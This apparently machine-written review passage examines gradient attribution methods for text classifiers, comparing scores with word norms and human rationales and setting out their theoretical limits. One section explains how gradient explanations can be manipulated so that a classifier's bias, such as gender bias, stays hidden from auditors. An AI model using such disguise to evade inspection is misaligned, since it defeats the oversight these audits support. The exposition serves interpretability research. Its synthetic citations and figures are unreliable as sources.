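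Results may be weaker for a text classifier than for CLIP. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compared language models trained on both images and text with text-only counterparts. Attention was less spread out for more concrete words, and this relationship was consistently stronger in the models trained with images. Attention patterns are not attribution scores, but the difference suggests that results from CLIP may not apply to models trained only on text.

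### Word salience without a classifier

An older study shows that a correlation of this size can arise with no classifier at all. Samardzhiev, Gargett and Bollegala (2017), in *Learning Neural Word Salience Scores*, gave every word a single adjustable weight, $q(w)$, and represented a sentence as the weighted sum of its words' embeddings:

$$s = \sum_{w} q(w)\,e_w$$

They adjusted the weights so that neighbouring sentences in a collection of 11,038 books had similar vectors and randomly paired sentences did not. A word's salience is the same in every text and measures how useful the word is for recognising neighbouring sentences, whereas an attribution score is the word's share of a classifier's output for one text.

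The researchers learnt separate weights for three standard sets of word embeddings and correlated them with human ratings.

| Embeddings | Concreteness | Imageability | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| CBOW | −0.35 | −0.37 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Skip-gram | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

The correlations for CBOW are negative, but their sign may be arbitrary. The training compares two sentences by the product of their vectors, $s_i \cdot s_j$. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses both vectors and leaves the product unchanged, so the training doesn't determine whether salient words get positive or negative weights. If so, all three sets of weights are moderately related to concreteness, and the direction of the relationship depends on the random starting values.

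Samardzhiev and colleagues conclude that salience is unrelated to emotional meaning. However, their figures for valence and arousal are identical in every row, which suggests a copying error, so at least one of the two results is uncertain.

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.27 are slightly larger than the 0.20 for integrated gradients on the original CLIP. The comparison is rough because the words and ratings differ, but it shows that a general measure of how informative words are, one that uses no images or labels, can correlate with concreteness about as strongly as CLIP's scores do.

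### Emotional words in sentiment models

Valence has been tested directly on text models. In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) trained two small transformers. One sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The other used transcripts of people telling stories from their lives to predict how positive they sounded from moment to moment.

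Their main method traces attention instead of computing gradients. It starts with one unit of attention at the final summary vector and divides it among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights, repeating this layer by layer until all the attention reaches the input words. The method ignores the feed-forward layers and the residual connections, so the scores measure where attention goes, not how the output would change.

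Attention scores have no sign, so Wu and colleagues expected high scores for both very pleasant and very unpleasant words. They averaged each word's scores over the test texts and fitted a curve to published valence ratings:

$$A_w = b_0 + b_1 V_w + b_2 V_w^2 + \epsilon$$

Here $A_w$ is the word's average score and $V_w$ its valence. A positive $b_2$ means a U-shaped relationship. For comparison, the same curve was fitted to a score based on the squared entries of the gradient.

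| Task | Words | $b_2$ for traced attention | $p$ for traced attention | $p$ for squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2,335 | 0.283 | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Life stories | 660 | 0.242 | below 0.001 | 0.28 |

The attention scores had the expected U shape, but it was weak. The reported test statistics imply that it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in scores on film reviews and 5.5 per cent on life stories. Part of the U shape could come from text length, because Wu and colleagues scaled the attention scores to sum to 1 in each text. Words in short texts therefore get higher scores, and short texts may contain a larger share of emotional words.

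The gradient scores showed no clear relationship with valence. Since both models predict sentiment, it is more likely that the scores are flawed than that the models ignore valence. Squaring the gradient lengths means a few extreme values can dominate a word's average. Saturation can also distort the averages.

This is still not strong evidence that attention is better than gradients. On film reviews, the two kinds of score correlated at 0.80. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other doesn't show that they differ significantly, especially when the effect is this small. A fair test would compare the two $b_2$ values directly, using scores scaled the same way.

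*Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* (Hayati, Kang and Ungar, 2021) found a clearer relationship between integrated gradients on BERT and human judgements. The human scores came from people who highlighted words in whole texts, so they are not word norms. Across the vocabulary, the correlation was 0.27 for a sentiment classifier and 0.29 for a classifier of joy, but only 0.09 for offensiveness. The offensiveness correlation rose to 0.22 among more frequent words, which suggests that noisy scores for rare words had hidden part of the relationship.

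### Properties a model encodes and properties it uses

Language models encode a lot of information about the concreteness and valence of words, but a classifier built on such a model doesn't necessarily use it. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tried to predict 58 word properties from ten models, including the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For each layer, they trained a *linear probe*, a regression that predicts human ratings from the model's internal vectors for the words. They also trained the same probe on shuffled ratings and subtracted its result from the original, because a probe with thousands of inputs can overfit.

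Frequency was easiest to read from early layers, while concreteness and valence were easiest to read from deeper ones. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model, which matters for BERT classifiers because their logits come from that layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that information can be present in a form that a linear probe misses, and that a model does not necessarily use a property that can be read from it.

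A classifier can encode a property of words without using it. Suppose a sentiment classifier summarises a review by two numbers, the average concreteness of its words and their average pleasantness, and the output layer has weights (0, 3). Reviews with the summaries (4.5, 0.2) and (1.5, 0.2) both have a logit of 0.6. A probe could recover concreteness perfectly from the first number, although concreteness has no effect on the label. Attribution scores could also correlate with concreteness if the pleasant words in the reviews happened to be concrete.

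In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang trained a small network, or probe, to predict nouns' concreteness ratings from the hidden states of four language models. Its predictions had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with the ratings when the models were given the noun in a sentence, and 0.98 when they were given the noun alone. The 0.98 is higher than the correlation of 0.92 between two collections of human ratings. The data could include up to 20 sentences for the same noun, so the probe could have memorised some of the ratings unless the test nouns were absent from the training data.

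Testing whether a model uses a property means changing that property and seeing whether the output changes. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), 40 people picked the odd one out from sets of three German nouns, which gave a measure of how similar they considered 40 words to be. The researchers then removed from the models' word embeddings whatever a linear regression could predict from concreteness. This made the embeddings agree less well with people's choices, while removing word frequency or length did not. Concreteness therefore accounts for some of the similarity between human and model representations. But the researchers did not run the models on the altered embeddings, so the result doesn't show whether the models use concreteness to produce their output.

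Ghosh and Jiang took the difference between the average hidden states for concrete and abstract nouns, and combined these differences across layers into a single direction. While a model rewrote a sentence, they pushed its hidden state along this direction. They asked the model only for a clear and natural rewrite. Human judges then counted how many of 100 rewrites had changed from figurative to literal language, or the reverse.

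| Model | Figurative to literal, unchanged | Figurative to literal, pushed | Literal to figurative, unchanged | Literal to figurative, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 68 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma2-9B | 52 | 67 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39 | 75 | 0 | 15 |

The direction clearly affects how these models write, but concreteness may not be the cause. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may also encode properties that correlate with concreteness. Pushing the hidden state equally far in a random direction would be a useful control, since any large disturbance might make a model drop a metaphor.

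One could run the same kind of test on a text classifier. Let $h$ be the hidden vector at some layer, $u$ the concreteness direction and $g$ the gradient of the logit with respect to $h$. For a small shift of size $\alpha$,

$$f(h + \alpha u) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, g \cdot u$$

If $g \cdot u$ is close to zero for nearly every text, small changes along the direction hardly affect the classifier, however well a probe can predict concreteness from that layer. Saturation can hide an effect here, as it can with word scores, so the result is worth confirming with larger shifts. It is also worth comparing with the results for random directions.

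Changing the words themselves avoids the need to find a direction. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), a study of how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment, builds test sentences from word norms. It divides the valence scale into five intervals, takes 100 common adjectives from each, and inserts them into sentence templates. For concreteness, one could fill the templates with concrete and abstract nouns with similar valence, arousal and frequency, and compare the average logits. A difference would show that the classifier responds differently to the two groups of nouns, though the cause could still be a property that wasn't matched.

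## Comparing scores with the words people mark in a text

Unlike word norms, people's marks in a text apply to the same occurrences of words as the attribution scores, so the comparison is closer to the classifier's task. But a mark reflects both how someone judges the word and whether they think it is relevant. Someone who leaves "delicious" unmarked in "the bread was delicious but we waited two hours" may well think the word is positive but doesn't matter to the verdict.

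### Passages meant to mobilise readers

Aghababaei and colleagues compared their agency scores with the passages that writers and readers had highlighted in the 802 appeals as most likely to move others to act. The appeals were 100 to 125 words long, on issues such as climate change and mental health, and at least two readers highlighted each appeal.

The analysis included only sentences in which people had highlighted some words. It compared how much of a sentence's agency fell on the highlighted words, on the same number of top-scoring words, and on the same number of randomly chosen words. The highlighted words contained over 40 per cent as much agency as the top-scoring words, even when they made up only a small part of the sentence. When the highlights were short, random words contained about 40 per cent as much as the highlighted words. Short highlights are more informative because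 any selection that covers nearly the whole sentence contains nearly all of its agency.

Before the comparison, Aghababaei and colleagues set to zero any word score whose sign was opposite to the sentence's total, and rescaled the others to add up to that total. Suppose six words score 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.3, and a reader highlights the first and the last. The highlighted scores add up to 0.2, which is 22 per cent of the 0.9 for the best two words. After the adjustment, they add up to 0.25 out of 0.45, or 56 per cent. For a short highlight in a single sentence, the adjustment can raise this percentage but not lower it, because the best choice of words includes none with the opposite sign. The raw scores would therefore probably have given a lower figure than the published one.

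The clean-up has a less predictable effect on the comparison with random words. Two random words would capture 0.17 on average, with or without it. In this example the clean-up makes the highlight look better, but if the reader had chosen the two top-scoring words, it would have cut their total from 0.9 to 0.45. Repeating the analysis on the raw scores would show which effect was larger.

Aghababaei and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients finds the agentic words and that people see agentic language as mobilising. The overlap between the scores and the highlights supports the two claims together, since the overlap would be surprising if either were false. A small overlap would have been harder to interpret, because the scores could be right and still disagree with the highlights. For example, a reader might find "children are going hungry" very mobilising although it expresses little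 agency.

### Words that convey a style

Hayati and colleagues had people and classifiers judge the same property. They chose 500 texts from four existing datasets to cover politeness, sentiment, offensiveness and five emotions. They hired 622 crowd workers in the United States, and three workers judged each text for each style. If workers thought a text had the style, they highlighted the words that gave them that impression. In the resulting dataset, HUMMINGBIRD, each word's score is the average of its marks, counting 1 for a cue, −1 for a cue to the opposite style and 0 for no mark.

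Of the eight styles, joy and sentiment had the highest correlations between BERT's scores and the human marks, at just under 0.3. BERT's scores matched the human marks better than a count of how often each word appeared in texts with the style. People marked "lovely" and "delightful" as polite, and both words also had high BERT scores for politeness. But some words that name a topic also had high scores, such as "scenes" for politeness and "movies" and "baseball" for joy, although people rarely marked them. In one text, people marked "understand" and "like" as polite, while BERT's scores for both words indicated impoliteness.

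Some of these odd words may reflect what the classifier learnt. Hayati and colleagues built a simple classifier that assigns a style to any text containing at least one of the top words on a list. Lists from human marks worked better than BERT's for most styles, even though they came from so few texts. BERT's list worked better for fear, and the researchers point to words such as "facebook" and "theatre", which appeared in the test data. Neither word is frightening, but both could help predict the label in this dataset. A classifier that relied on them would probably do worse on texts from elsewhere.

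Disagreement among the workers also limits how high the correlations could be. They agreed on 73.2 per cent of judgements about whole texts but only 27.7 per cent of those about words. Hayati and colleagues add that BERT takes more context into account, while people pick the most obvious words.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Disagreeing Rationales* that annotators disagree about hate speech too. HateXplain contains some 20,000 English social media posts in which three people marked the words that justified their label. Agreement on the marks was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators. Studies usually combine the marks by majority vote, which keeps no words if three people each mark a different one.

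The choice of measure can reverse which classifier appears to agree better with human marks. Muscato and colleagues trained one classifier on the majority's marks and another on every word that anyone had marked, and compared the classifiers' attention weights with human marks. The second classifier did better on a measure of overlap (0.495 against 0.141) but much worse on the area under the precision–recall curve (0.239 against 0.745), which measures how well the weights rank marked words above unmarked ones.

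### A radiologist and a classifier

Experts may agree more about words with a technical meaning. Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models for neuroradiology protocol*, trained classifiers to choose one of ten protocols from a doctor's written order for an MRI scan. They averaged each word's integrated-gradients scores over all the orders for a protocol. One radiologist rated how strongly the words influenced the choice of protocol, as 0 (neutral), 0.5 (slight) or 1 (strong). The study compares lists of top words but does not report a correlation.

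For the seizure protocol, the radiologist considered "seizure" and "epilepsy" important, and BERT gave both words high scores. The radiologist also considered "hippocampus" and "temporal lobe" important, but BERT gave them low scores. For brain tumours, BERT gave high scores to "rule" and "date", which Talebi and colleagues attribute to bias. But "rule" may have come from phrases like "rule out metastases". If doctors write this more often in orders for some protocols than for others, the word helps predict the protocol, even though a radiologist would never cite it as a reason.

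Talebi and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected the classifier. Deleting the highest-scoring words from each order lowered BERT's F1 from 0.89 to 0.62, while deleting the lowest-scoring words lowered it only to 0.86. The scores therefore helped identify which words the classifier needed. This doesn't settle the question about "rule", because the test removed whichever words ranked highest in each order. A direct test would be to delete "rule out" wherever it occurs and count how often the chosen protocol changes.

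### Accurate classifiers with odd word lists

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily produce a word list that makes more sense to people. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*, turned several classifiers into *lexica*, lists that give each word one score regardless of context. Crowd workers saw the top words without any sentence, so their judgements are more like word norms than like marks in a text. They decided whether each word described the sentiment, was related to it or was unrelated. A word counted as reasonable if 80 per cent of responses put it in one of the first two categories.

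The table shows sentiment results for words that appeared at least five times in the training data. The masking method scores a word by how much the output changes when a mask replaces it.

| Classifier | Source of the word scores | F1 of the classifier | Reasonable words (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on averaged word vectors | Output for the word alone | 0.852 | 63.7 |
| DistilBERT | Masking | 0.900 | 56.2 |
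| DistilBERT | SHAP | 0.900 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | Masking | 0.919 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | SHAP | 0.919 | 35.8 |

RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but barely a third of its top words seemed reasonable. One likely reason is that a word's effect in RoBERTa depends on the sentence, which a single score per word does not capture. The two rows for DistilBERT come from the same classifier, so the gap between 56.2 and 35.4 per cent must instead come from the scoring method.

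Geng and colleagues also compared the small network's lexicon with SHAP scores for RoBERTa on words in example sentences. SHAP tended to highlight neutral words next to the emotional ones, and sometimes punctuation. The lexicon avoided this but marked "fabulous" as positive in "anything but fabulous". They conclude that lexicon scores pick out explanatory words more reliably, but they base this on their own reading of the sentences, since the crowd workers judged only the word lists.

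Explaining a classifier is a different task from explaining how people express emotion. A psychologist who wants to know which words express joy may prefer a lexicon of human word ratings, while someone auditing RoBERTa needs to know whether the model reacts to punctuation.

### Poor scores or a different way of deciding

When attribution scores disagree with human marks, the scores may misrepresent the classifier, or the classifier may not make decisions the way people do. The amount of disagreement cannot show which explanation is correct, because either can produce any amount.

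In recent work on HateXplain, agreement with the words people marked depended on both the attribution method and the classifier. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured agreement as the area under the precision–recall curve. Integrated gradients scored 0.52 on BERT and 0.56 on RoBERTa, while SHAP scored 0.43 and 0.48 on the same classifiers, so these gaps come from the methods. When RoBERTa was also trained to predict which words people had marked, the integrated gradients score rose from 0.55 to 0.58. This gain doesn't prove that the classifier now relies more on those words to choose the label, because it could have learnt to predict the marks without using them for that.

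Removing the unmarked words from a text tests whether a classifier relies on them, without requiring attribution scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, gave four small language models only the words that people had marked in texts from six datasets. BERT was generally less confident of the correct label than with the full text, while ModernBERT was more confident on average. The unmarked words therefore affected both models, and a perfectly faithful attribution method would give some of those words substantial scores and so disagree with the marks. As in other deletion tests, though, part of the change may occur because the remaining fragments are unlike normal text.

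A researcher can find out which explanation applies to a particular disagreement by masking the disputed words and checking how the classifier's output changes. For each text, the researcher first masks the words that people marked but that have low scores. In a second run, the researcher masks the same number of unmarked words with high scores, and in a third, random words.

| Words that change the output more than random words do | Most likely explanation |
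|---|---|
| Only those that people marked | The scores are poor |
| Only those with high scores | The classifier decides differently from people |
| Both | The scores and the marks each miss something |
| Neither | Other words carry the same information, or the disputed words matter little |

A useful second version of the test replaces words with plausible alternatives, which keeps the text natural. For the joy classifier, one could replace "baseball" with "chess".

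Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, ran a similar test on four open language models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They masked words in film review sentences and news articles about forced labour, and measured how far the models' preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words people had marked generally lowered this preference faster than masking the words with the highest LRP scores, and gradient times input did worse than LRP. The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, and to source labels such as "Reuters".

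Part of the human marks' advantage came from the model itself, so this result does not necessarily mean that the attribution scores were poor. Brandl and Eberle tested the human-marked words on the model and masked those with the largest effect first. For the attribution scores, the masking order came from the scores alone. Masking equally large sets of words all at once would be a fairer comparison.

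### How people read highlighted text

Researchers sometimes show people a text with the scores as colours and ask if the explanation looks right, instead of asking them to mark words. The answers then also depend on how people perceive the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with darker colours for words that were supposedly more important to a sentiment classifier. The scores were random. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model.

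Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But for the same colour, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people's own views of what mattered influenced their ratings. Word length also had an effect in a German study about fact-checking and in a third study that used real integrated-gradients scores.

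How important a word seems also depends on its neighbours. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a dark word made the word after it seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "ski racer", and less important if they were unrelated. With real SHAP scores, a dark word instead made the word before it seem more important when the two formed a phrase.

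A researcher can avoid these distortions by collecting people's marks before they see any scores and computing the agreement from the numbers. When scores are displayed, Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length. However, bars may be more tiring to read. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested several ways of displaying attention weights in medical documents, and readers reported the most effort and frustration with bars. The highest average rating for the usefulness of the highlighted words was about 3 out of 5.

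## What gradient attribution cannot show

A better baseline, more steps or more careful scaling can reduce some errors in attribution scores. Other limits remain because each score is a single number for one word, calculated from gradients on one text. Most of these limits can be partly overcome, usually by changing the text and running the classifier again.

### Words that only matter together

Suppose a classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 only when a review contains both "not" and "bad". Let $n$ and $b$ stand for the two words, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the word's actual embedding, so that $f = nb$. On the straight path of integrated gradients (IG), both variables equal $\alpha$, and the gradient for either word is also $\alpha$:

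$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = \mathrm{IG}_{\text{bad}} = \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

A classifier with $f = 0.5n + 0.5b$, in which the words act independently, gives the same two scores. But deleting "bad" lowers the output by 1 in the first classifier and by 0.5 in the second.

In a real sentiment classifier, "bad" would also have an effect of its own. Suppose $f = -2b + 3nb$, so the output is −2 for "bad", 0 for "not" and 1 for "not bad". IG now gives "not" a score of 1.5 and "bad" a score of −0.5. Deleting "bad" lowers the output from 1 to 0, although someone might conclude from its negative score that the review would look more positive without it.

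IG doesn't always split the credit evenly either. For $f = n^2b$, it gives "not" two thirds of the credit and "bad" one third, although this function has the same output as $nb$ for all four texts made by including or leaving out each word. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG gives interchangeable words equal scores, but this guarantee does not cover $n^2b$, because $n$ and $b$ are not interchangeable in it. The uneven split comes entirely from points on the path where the embeddings are only partly present, which correspond to no text.

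One remedy is to score pairs of words. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply IG a second time, to the IG scores themselves, to measure how much one feature affects another's score. For features $i$ and $j$ with a baseline of zero, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = x_i x_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f(\alpha\beta x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

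Two classifiers gave opposite predictions for the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" was negative by itself. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

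Even this method doesn't separate the words' joint effect completely from their individual effects. For $f = nb$, it assigns 0.5 to the pair and 0.25 to each word alone, although neither word does anything alone. Running the classifier on four versions of the text gives a cleaner answer:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only "not"}) - f(\text{only "bad"}) + f(\text{neither})$$

This equals 1 for $nb$ and 3 for $-2b + 3nb$, the coefficient of the joint term in each case. The classifier has to process texts with words missing, and a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words, so the method suits a few chosen phrases better than a whole dataset.

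Interactions can also involve more than two words. *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025) scored whole phrases in a BERT classifier of hate speech. The phrase scores did well on adapted deletion tests. The method's scores for single words agreed better with human marks than those of IG and SHAP, but were less faithful. By design, the method never gives a phrase a negative score or a lower score than any of its parts, so it can't show that "not" weakens "bad".

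Interactions between words affect a comparison with word ratings because they shift attribution between words with different ratings. If "wooden" is negative only beside a word like "acting", IG may assign part of the negative attribution to "acting". Averaging over many reviews won't remove this effect if the two words usually occur together.

### A theorem about guessing

The score of −0.5 for "bad" suggested the wrong direction for the effect of deleting the word. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about such inferences. It applies to methods that are both complete and *linear*, including IG and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

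Three models with a single feature illustrate the basic problem. The feature has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Each model's output starts at 0, and its slope changes when the feature reaches 0.5.

| Slope from 0 to 0.5 | Slope above 0.5 | Score at 1 | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | No change |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Output falls |

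Completeness makes the score 1 in every case, because the output always goes from 0 to 1. No one can therefore use the score to predict which way the output will move next.

To state the theorem, take two possible behaviours of the model close to the input, such as "flat" and "rising". Someone sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let *specificity* be the probability of recognising a flat model and *sensitivity* the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the worst case among all the models under consideration. Then any rule for deciding satisfies

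$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The proof shows that for any attribution score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, so a flat model and a rising one can share the same score. A rule that uses the score to recognise every rising model must therefore misclassify some flat model. Tossing a coin correctly identifies rising models half the time and flat models half the time, and no rule based on the score can achieve a better trade-off.

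The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of interest. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in the chosen way near the input and vary as needed elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, and a word's embedding is such a group.

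The theorem concerns only complete and linear attribution methods, and only inferences about how the output responds to changes. Sarpong and Commey therefore put it too broadly when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. The scores still give the right answer if the model is linear, and the plain gradient does so for a small enough change. The theorem also describes the worst case among possible models, and training might produce models for which the scores are more informative.

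Bilodeau and colleagues tested this last possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They measured how well each attribution method could be used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

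None of these experiments used text, and the theorem fits text imperfectly because people edit a review by deleting or replacing words, not by moving an embedding slightly. Deletion is a large change that may end exactly at the baseline. If it does, and the text has only one word, completeness makes the IG score equal to the effect of deleting that word. With several words, even the sign of the score can be wrong, as "not bad" shows. Replacing a word with one of many alternatives is closer to the case the theorem covers, because the score contains no information about the alternatives.

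Testing the model directly avoids the problem. Suppose a model's output changes no faster than its input, and a researcher wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in the input can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random trials would detect such sensitivity over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives five trials. A specific question therefore takes far fewer trials than an open-ended one. Replacing "bad" with 20 other adjectives takes 20 runs of the classifier, whereas IG may need 300 steps for one text.

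### Nearly the same predictions, different gradients

A classifier's predictions don't determine its gradients, because two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 10.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, used this fact to make gradient attributions for BERT classifiers misleading. They combined each classifier with a small second network that had large gradients at chosen words but hardly affected the predictions. In sentiment classification, 99 per cent of predictions stayed the same, but the share of sentences in which the first word had the highest gradient-times-input score rose from 8.3 to 99.5 per cent. The same technique could hide a strong gender bias in a classifier that sorted biographies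 into those of surgeons and physicians.

The change affected IG much less. The share of sentences in which the first word had the highest IG score rose only from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent. Adding up slopes along a path cancels most of a small ripple, as completeness requires. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, that share rose to 47.8 per cent.

Researchers who train their own classifier need not worry about deliberate disguise, but auditors may receive a model from a company with an interest in the result. For everyone else, these experiments are a reason not to rely on plain gradients alone, since training never directly controls them.

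Logits allow a larger change in the scores with no change at all in the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

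This could produce a correlation with concreteness in a classifier that ignores it. Give the toy classifier a second logit for "negative" that is always 0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Now let every word add its concreteness rating to both logits. For "soup was wonderful", IG with a baseline that adds nothing to either logit gives these scores:

| Word | Concreteness | "Positive" logit, before | "Positive" logit, after | "Negative" logit, after | Difference, after |
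|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| was | 2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | −0.1 |
| wonderful | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Correlation with concreteness | | −0.36 | 0.48 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

The classifier gives every review the same probability as before, but the correlation for the "positive" logit has changed sign. Taking the difference between the two logits removes the function that was added to both. With more than two classes, subtracting the average of all the logits from each one also removes it. A classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid doesn't have this ambiguity.

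Using probabilities would also remove the added function, but would bring back the flat part of the curve. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in a similar way. After the change, heat maps based on its logits kept highlighting the upper left corner, while those based on probabilities were unaffected. The problem can also arise unintentionally. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients.

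Logit gradients in ordinary networks nevertheless look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit can be read as a measure of how typical an input is of its class. Its gradient would then show what makes the input more typical, rather than what distinguishes one class from another. When they trained image classifiers to model typical inputs better, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and training them to model those inputs less well had the opposite effect. If text classifiers behave similarly, a word could score highly on the "positive" logit because it is common in film reviews of every kind.

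The same ambiguity affects deletion tests that measure the change in a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Randomising the weights

If attribution scores reflect what a classifier has learnt, they should change when random numbers replace its weights. A 2018 study of image classifiers introduced this test, replacing the weights layer by layer from the output down. Sources disagree on whether IG passes. Sarpong and Commey list it as passing, while Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, describe it as failing on images. The disagreement probably comes from how similarity between heat maps is measured. In their image experiments, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the original and randomised heat maps fell to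 about zero, while a measure of visual similarity stayed high. IG multiplies the gradient by the input, so the outline of the object remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the test on a BERT classifier of film review sentences. The median similarity between IG scores before and after randomisation was close to zero, even when only the output layer was randomised. They argue that the problem seen in images does not arise in text because summing over an embedding's entries cancels the contribution of the input.

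That conclusion is safer for signed scores than for unsigned ones. A random output layer can reverse the sign of every score. If it does so in half the trials, the median similarity will be about zero even though the same words have the largest absolute scores each time. Computing the similarity of the absolute scores would show whether this happened.

Results for unsigned scores are less reassuring. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested four BERT-type models on four datasets. They compared each trained classifier with a copy trained from different initial random weights in the output layers, and with a copy whose output layers were random and untrained. The gradient-based scores were L2 norms. For each comparison, the table shows the average overlap between the two classifiers' top-scoring quarters of tokens, as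 a percentage of all tokens in either quarter.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained output layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

The gradient methods picked many of the same tokens whether or not the output layers had learnt the task, whereas two random selections would overlap by about 14 per cent. SHAP was much better at distinguishing output layers that had learnt the task from those that had not.

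The "untrained" copy kept all the trained layers below the output layers, so some overlap was likely. The result shows that a list of top words can look much the same when the output layers are untrained, but not that IG would give the same scores in a fully random network. A correlation between such scores and concreteness could therefore also appear without trained output layers, so it needs to be compared with the correlation from an untrained or shuffled-label classifier.

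Zafar and colleagues also found that deleting the top tokens changed the untrained classifiers' predictions sooner than deleting random tokens did. They treat this as a warning about deletion tests. But a classifier with random output layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words, so the overlap between top tokens is better evidence of a problem.

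The overlap of only 56 per cent between two trained classifiers does not prove that IG is unstable. The classifiers agreed on most test texts, but they may have relied on different words when a review contained several that supported the same label. They may also have behaved differently on the partly blank inputs along the IG path.

### How far methods disagree

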